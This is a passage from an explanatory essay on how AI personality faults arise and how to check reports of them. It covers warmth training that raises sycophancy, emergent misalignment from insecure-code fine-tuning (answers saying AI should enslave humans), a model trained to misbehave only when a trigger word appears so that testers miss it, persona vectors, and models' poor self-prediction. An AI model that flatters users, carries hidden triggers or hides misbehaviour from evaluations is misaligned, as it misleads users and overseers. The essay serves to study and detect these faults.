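The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, whereas Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed only warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on factual and medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

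All five models became less accurate. The increase in wrong answers ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions, with an average of 7.43. The tone and content of the user's message changed the size of the gap between warm and original models:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
| --- | --- |
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
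| Question with a false belief | 11 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |

The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. That average is a better guide to the effect of warmth when the user simply asked something.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. To test whether training on any rewritten replies would damage the models, they trained three of them on a cold, concise version of the same conversations. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length still left an increase of 6.99 points. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect.

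The cold control is strong evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors, but it doesn't identify what. The rewritten replies were validating as well as friendly, and a model that learns to validate people may also validate their mistakes. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so they may have missed some that softened a correction. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but leave open whether that would preserve both warmth and honesty.

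The connection between warmth and error may come from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind. A company that builds a companion chatbot would therefore need to retest its accuracy after making it friendlier, preferably using messages in which a sad user states a false belief.

### From insecure code to a bad character

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which training a model on one bad habit seemed to change its whole character. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time in tests.

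It also began to give disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans, illegal or dangerous advice, and praise for Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers didn't want, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

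Betley and colleagues ran controls that narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The assistant was then helping a teacher rather than quietly sabotaging a customer. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the answers and learns to be the kind of assistant that would sabotage a customer, which also gives bad advice about other subjects.

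An explicit request for insecure code stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, but the Nerdy prompt didn't stop the goblins from spreading. One possible reason is that a request for insecure code fully explains why the answer contains it, whereas a request for playfulness only partly explains why an answer mentions goblins. The two cases also differed in the size and method of training.

Researchers could now test this more directly. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a small model that answered 10,000 ordinary prompts after being given the opening words of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to include a goblin in every answer. When asked for the time in Perth, it cited the ancient wisdom of the goblins. Researchers could train one model on such answers with the goblin instruction visible and another with only the request for playfulness visible, then compare how often each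 mentions goblins in ordinary conversation.

Betley and colleagues also tried training data with no code in it. They told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, and its continuations often included numbers such as 666. They then removed the instruction and trained another model on the results. This model also gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data. Cloud and colleagues used number sequences from a model trained on insecure code, and deleted 34 numbers with strong associations, including 666. A model trained on the filtered sequences still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, ten times the rate in the controls.

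These percentages depend heavily on how the model is questioned. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected, with GPT-4o as the judge of harm, so it isn't an estimate of how often such a model would hurt an ordinary user. Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict harm in practice. Tests can also miss misbehavior. The researchers were able to train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the user's message, and a tester who never used the word would have found nothing wrong.

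Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirmed that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven from question to question. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well with less of the broader damage. Other remedies look more promising. Betley and colleagues cite one experiment in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure, and in which a little further training on harmless examples notably reduced it. On that evidence, a company that accidentally included a few bad examples in a large dataset would probably not end up with a broadly misaligned model.

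### Measuring a trait inside the model

All these faults showed up in a model's answers. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed looking for a trait inside the model, using what they call persona vectors. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers associated with a trait such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which needs only a plain-language description of the trait to start.

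The researcher first writes contrasting instructions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives a pair about a man called Alex. In one version, his opinions evaporate the moment he senses disagreement. In the other, he changes his mind only when someone genuinely persuades him. The model then answers questions under each version, for example about whether Alex thinks his friend's business idea is brilliant. The researcher averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

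persona vector = average for sycophantic answers − average for honest answers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the sycophantic answers average (5, 3) and the honest ones average (1, 0). The persona vector is the difference, (4, 3), and its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5. To measure how far a new activation points in this direction, one multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the vector, adds the results and divides by 5. The honest average scores (1 × 4 + 0 × 3)/5 = 0.8, and the sycophantic average scores 5.8.

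Suppose a model's typical activation is (2, 1) before an update, which scores 2.2, and (4, 2) afterwards, which scores 4.4. The increase is a warning that the update has moved the model towards sycophancy, perhaps before any user has complained. The developer can also use the vector to lower the score: subtracting 0.44 times (4, 3) from the new activation gives (2.24, 0.68), which scores 2.2 again.

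Adding or subtracting persona vectors, either during training or while the model is answering, changes the level of emergent misalignment, according to Betley and colleagues' review. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes later work that computed ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and combined them to control several traits at once. This is closer to a game designer's sliders than putting a word in a prompt is.

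It is less settled whether this misalignment can be predicted. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations on the test questions alone, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. The training also changed activations on the training prompts and the test questions in ways that overlapped moderately to strongly. Both results suggest that some of the misalignment is foreseeable, though Zhang and colleagues describe part of their evidence only as "potential signals".

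The vector also depends on how the personas are described. The sycophantic Alex is enthusiastic and eager to please as well as dishonest, while the honest Alex is careful and self-possessed. Subtracting one from the other may therefore produce a vector that mixes flattery with warmth, and suppressing it could make the model colder as well as more honest. Contrasting a warm, honest Alex with a warm, dishonest one would help separate flattery from warmth.

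Pushing the activation back doesn't undo the training either. In the example, the corrected activation has its old score but is (2.24, 0.68) instead of the original (2, 1), so the update's other changes remain. Someone also has to think of a trait before computing a vector for it. OpenAI could have computed one for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, since its staff had already discussed that risk, but it would have had little reason to compute one for goblins.

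## How to test whether a reported personality bug is real

OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's talk of goblins because it could search its own training data and rewards. Someone who reads on a forum that a game character or chatbot has turned strange usually has only the report. Six checks can help, listed roughly from least to most effort: find the earliest source, see whether later sources are independent of it, check whether the proposed cause is possible in the program, reproduce the behaviour against a control, change only the suspected cause, and ask the developers. A report can pass some checks and fail others, because people often describe a real behaviour but explain it wrongly.

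### Tracing the story

The earliest source shows how long after the event a story appeared, and often what the original version was before people embellished it. The Gandhi overflow story appeared about 21 years after the game. That delay is suspicious but doesn't disprove the story, because real faults can also go unreported for years. News of "YEILD" spread only in 2018, two years after *Civilization VI* came out. Old forum posts disappear, so a researcher can only claim to have found the earliest *known* source.

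Later sources make a claim more credible only if they add firsthand observations. In circular reporting, several sources seem independent but all go back to one. In 2008, for example, a student invented the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to an online encyclopedia. Several British newspapers repeated it, and an encyclopedia editor could then have cited them as proof.

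Shared mistakes and wording suggest that reports were copied. A version number, a saved game or a recording suggests that somebody checked the game itself. PC Gamer added evidence about "YEILD" by running its own matches, while many articles about the *Elite Dangerous* superweapons reworked one announcement. Independent witnesses can still all be wrong in the same way, for instance if each mistakes a leader's deterrence for aggression.

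### Could the program do it?

The next check for a game is to work out on paper whether the proposed cause could produce the behaviour. This can rule out an explanation without anyone playing the game. For example, a rating of 255 can't make Gandhi uniquely violent if the program treats it the same as a 3.

Disproving the explanation for a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour never happened. Gandhi did threaten players with nuclear weapons, for example. The opposite mistake is to assume that something happened because the rules allow it, as with the minotaur's attack on the unicorn in *Oblivion*.

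### Half a million sightings without a bug

A large number of reports seems like strong evidence, but a popular game produces a lot of them even when it works perfectly. Suppose a million people each play ten games, and a peaceful leader makes a nuclear threat in 5% of games because the designers allowed it:

1,000,000 × 10 × 0.05 = 500,000 sightings

About 40% of the players, or 401,000 people, would see at least one threat, since the chance of getting through ten games without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Around 11,500 players would see threats in three or more of their ten games and could reasonably suspect that something was wrong with their copy. If people posted about one sighting in a thousand, there would be 500 truthful posts.

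Now suppose a bug raises the rate from 5% to 6%. That adds 100,000 sightings and 100 posts, but someone reading the forum couldn't infer a higher rate from seeing 600 posts instead of 500 without knowing how many games people had played and how readily they posted. A funny screenshot can easily change how readily people post by more than a fifth. Reports help testers decide what to test, and a detailed one may even identify the cause, but their number is weak evidence of how often something happens.

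### Testing against a control

Measuring a rate requires a control, such as a copy of *Aliens: Colonial Marines* with the typo corrected. If the behaviour is more common in the suspect version than in the control, the difference is probably real. Its cause is still uncertain, though, if the two versions differ in several ways. Changing only the suspected cause, as the players' mod for "YEILD" did, avoids this problem. The result still shows only that the change matters in the tested setting. For instance, staging a skooma murder in the current version of *Oblivion* wouldn't explain the one that happened before release.

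Rare behaviour requires far more trials than most people expect. Suppose a chatbot gives a hostile reply 2% of the time under its old system prompt, and the tester wants to know whether a new prompt has doubled that to 4%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the prompts don't differ, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of replies needed from each prompt is approximately

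n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, this is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 replies per prompt. The tester would then expect about 23 hostile replies from the old prompt and 46 from the new one.

| Rate with the old prompt | Rate with the new prompt | Replies needed from each |
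| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,820 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 10% | about 135 |

Someone who tries the new prompt 50 times and sees nothing wrong has learned very little, because a problem that appears in 4% of replies would be missed by 13% of such tests. The formula also assumes that the replies are independent and that the tester has chosen one thing to count. A tester who checks 20 different habits should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

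### Asking the developers

Developers are the best sources on what they intended, as Jon Shafer was on his joke about Gandhi. They are less reliable about how old code worked, and they may want to protect their product or a good story.

It helps to ask for checkable details, such as the three aggression levels that Brian Reynolds remembered. When a memory conflicts with a dated record, such as source code or patch notes, the record usually deserves more weight. But patch notes may record a change without giving the reason, and a list of fixes leaves out the faults that nobody noticed.

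### Did GPT-4 take a winter break?

In December 2023, ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change "certainly isn't intentional", according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. Some users proposed that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December, and was imitating them because it had access to the date.

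Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers when told it is December. He changed only the suspected cause, giving the model the same programming task under two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other December. In his post, reproduced by Willison (2023), he reported 477 answers for each month, averaging 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. A t-test comparing the two averages gave a probability of less than one in four million that a gap that large would arise by chance.

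Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths didn't follow the bell curve a t-test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he used a more suitable test and found no significant difference. CIO Dive also mentions that some users had trouble reproducing Lynch's result.

The failure to find the difference weakens Lynch's result more than the objection to the t-test does, because the t-test is usually reliable on uneven data when each group has 477 answers. How much it weakens the result depends on the size of the replication. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters in answer length, so a replication would need about 140 answers per month to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 212 characters. A much smaller one could easily have missed a real effect.

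Even if the effect was real, it would explain very little of what users had complained about. They said the model refused to finish tasks, but few people would notice a program that was 5% shorter, and the shorter code might even be better. Some of the refusals began in late November, after Thanksgiving, when the date in the prompt would not yet have been in December. Lynch also used only one task and two months. A stronger test would have used many tasks and all twelve months, and counted how often the model left the work unfinished.

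A more ordinary explanation is that the model itself may have changed. That July, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had reported that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed over time and in some cases got significantly worse. The winter break explanation was a reasonable guess, and somebody tested it quickly, but the evidence never established it.

### Claude in 2025: real faults, wrong suspect

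In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had got worse. Some suspected that the company was deliberately lowering quality, and Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic addressed such accusations directly. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) confirmed the decline, traced it to three overlapping bugs, and denied that the company ever reduced quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

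The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change sent more of them to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

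This bug led users to give honest but contradictory reports. At the 0.8% misrouting rate, a user who sent 100 messages would have had about a 55% chance of at least one being misrouted if the system had routed each message independently. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so the failures clustered. Some users got one bad answer after another while others got none.

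Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected how Claude chose its next token, a word or piece of a word. The program calculates a probability for each possible token and picks from the more likely ones, but the bug sometimes removed the most likely one. This could depend on what the computer had run just before, or on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but undid the suspected change there as a precaution.

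These were execution faults, similar to the misdirected pointer in *Elite Dangerous*. They also show that a developer can be right that the model hasn't changed and still miss the problem. When users complained about Claude 3 in April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model file never changed, that every server ran the same software, and that he could see nowhere for "drift" to happen (quoted in Willison, 2024). The 2025 bugs were in the routing, the server settings and the software that turns probabilities into words, so they could change the answers without changing the model file. It would be better to ask developers about everything between the user's message and the reply.

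Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's servers, so they have to take its denial partly on trust. Still, the bugs explain the complaints better than cost-cutting does, since cost-cutting could weaken answers but wouldn't normally add Thai characters to them.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where things had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

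### Three changes at once in 2026

Something similar happened the following spring, when Claude Code users reported that it had become less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, again found three causes, but this time they were of three different kinds:

| Change | Active | Kind of problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
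| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | deliberate design choice, which Anthropic later called the wrong tradeoff |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn after an hour's break, instead of once | 26 March to 10 April | execution fault |
| New prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | specification error |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline. The changes also overlapped. After Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April, users who returned to old sessions had a forgetful agent for three more days and could reasonably have concluded that the fix hadn't worked.

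The new line set a limit of 25 words between actions and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no problems. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. This is good evidence that the line did some harm, though Anthropic says it did so in combination with other prompt changes.

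One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 actions by the agent, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ (2026) reports that the symptoms she described closely matched Anthropic's account, although the account didn't confirm all her claims. A before-and-after comparison like hers can show that the agent's behaviour changed, but the work in the sessions may also have changed.

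A report can also point to the wrong cause. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that one suspected setting only hid the model's thinking from the screen and did not change how much it thought. Someone who judged the model by its visible thinking could have concluded that it was thinking much less when only the display had changed.

### Why not just ask the model?

Testers can ask a language model why it behaved oddly, which they could not do with Civilization's Gandhi. The model's answer is often fluent and even apologetic, but it is weak evidence.

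Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They measured 12 models and variants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine evaluations. One recorded how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. They then asked each model how often it would behave in these ways in various situations and compared its predictions with the measured rates.

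| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Observing other models therefore predicted a model's behaviour much better than asking the model itself. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to pushback on any subject. The models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. The larger models' self-reports weren't significantly more accurate, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

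Explaining behaviour afterwards has a similar weakness to predicting it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model computes its explanation separately, after it has given the answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever caused the answer. The model may instead build a plausible story from the text so far. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models explained their judgements about a writer's age after learning the truth. A model blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions, but the model that described its own bias most fluently was also the one most influenced by it.

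Some evidence suggests that a model's reports about itself can be accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey calls the overall results mixed. Other researchers have altered a model's internal activity and found that it sometimes reports the change. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that four models often reported such tampering when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards an idea. The models may have detected something unusual without identifying what it was.

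Chatbots that can search the web create a new way for reporting to become circular. Grok found the "MechaHitler" meme online and gave it as its own surname. A chatbot could similarly read an article about its supposed bug and repeat the article's explanation, which a user could then post as the chatbot's own admission.

The model's account can still suggest a test. If the account gives a line in the system prompt as the cause, the developer can remove that line and count how often the behavior recurs.

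### What is harder than with a game

A *Civilization VI* player who suspected the science value of 150 could change it to 15 and run the match again. Someone using a language model over the internet can change the prompt and a few settings, but usually can't see the model's internal numbers or the software around it. An outsider therefore can't test many explanations that a modder could check in an afternoon.

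The outputs also vary, partly because the program deliberately picks each token with some randomness. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities themselves also change slightly between identical requests. A server processes several people's requests together, and the other requests in the group can affect the calculation. The next request may also go to a different machine. A single answer, whether surprising or normal, therefore can't show whether a model has changed.

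Sometimes a company has changed the model without telling users. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in its safety tests. A company can also keep a general name while replacing the model behind it, as DeepSeek did several times with "deepseek-chat".

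Outsiders can detect some of these changes cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. If the average probabilities shift by more than their usual variation, the service has probably changed. They found more than 30 likely changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year. But fewer than a quarter of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. The method also can't show whether a shift came from a change in the model's personality or a change in hardware, such as a new graphics chip.

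A tester comparing two prompts can reduce the risk from hidden updates by choosing a dated version of the model and mixing the two prompts in random order. If all the "May" requests ran on Monday and all the "December" ones on Tuesday, the effect of an update on Monday night would look like a winter break.

Alternating doesn't help with a complaint that a model has got worse since last month, because the old version may no longer be available. Testing that complaint requires measurements from last month. Marginlab, an independent tracker, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the success rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points in a day, 4.8 points over 350 tasks, or 2.3 points over 1,400 tasks to count as significant. The harmful prompt line of April 2026 was active for four days, or about 200 tasks, so the rate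 would have had to fall by 6 or 7 points to count as significant, and a 3-point drop would probably have gone unnoticed.

In a January 2026 discussion of a test that ran 50 tasks once a day, a co-author of the benchmark SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day instead. In the same discussion, Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed a real fault that had lasted from 26 to 28 January. The daily test would have run only two or three times in that period.
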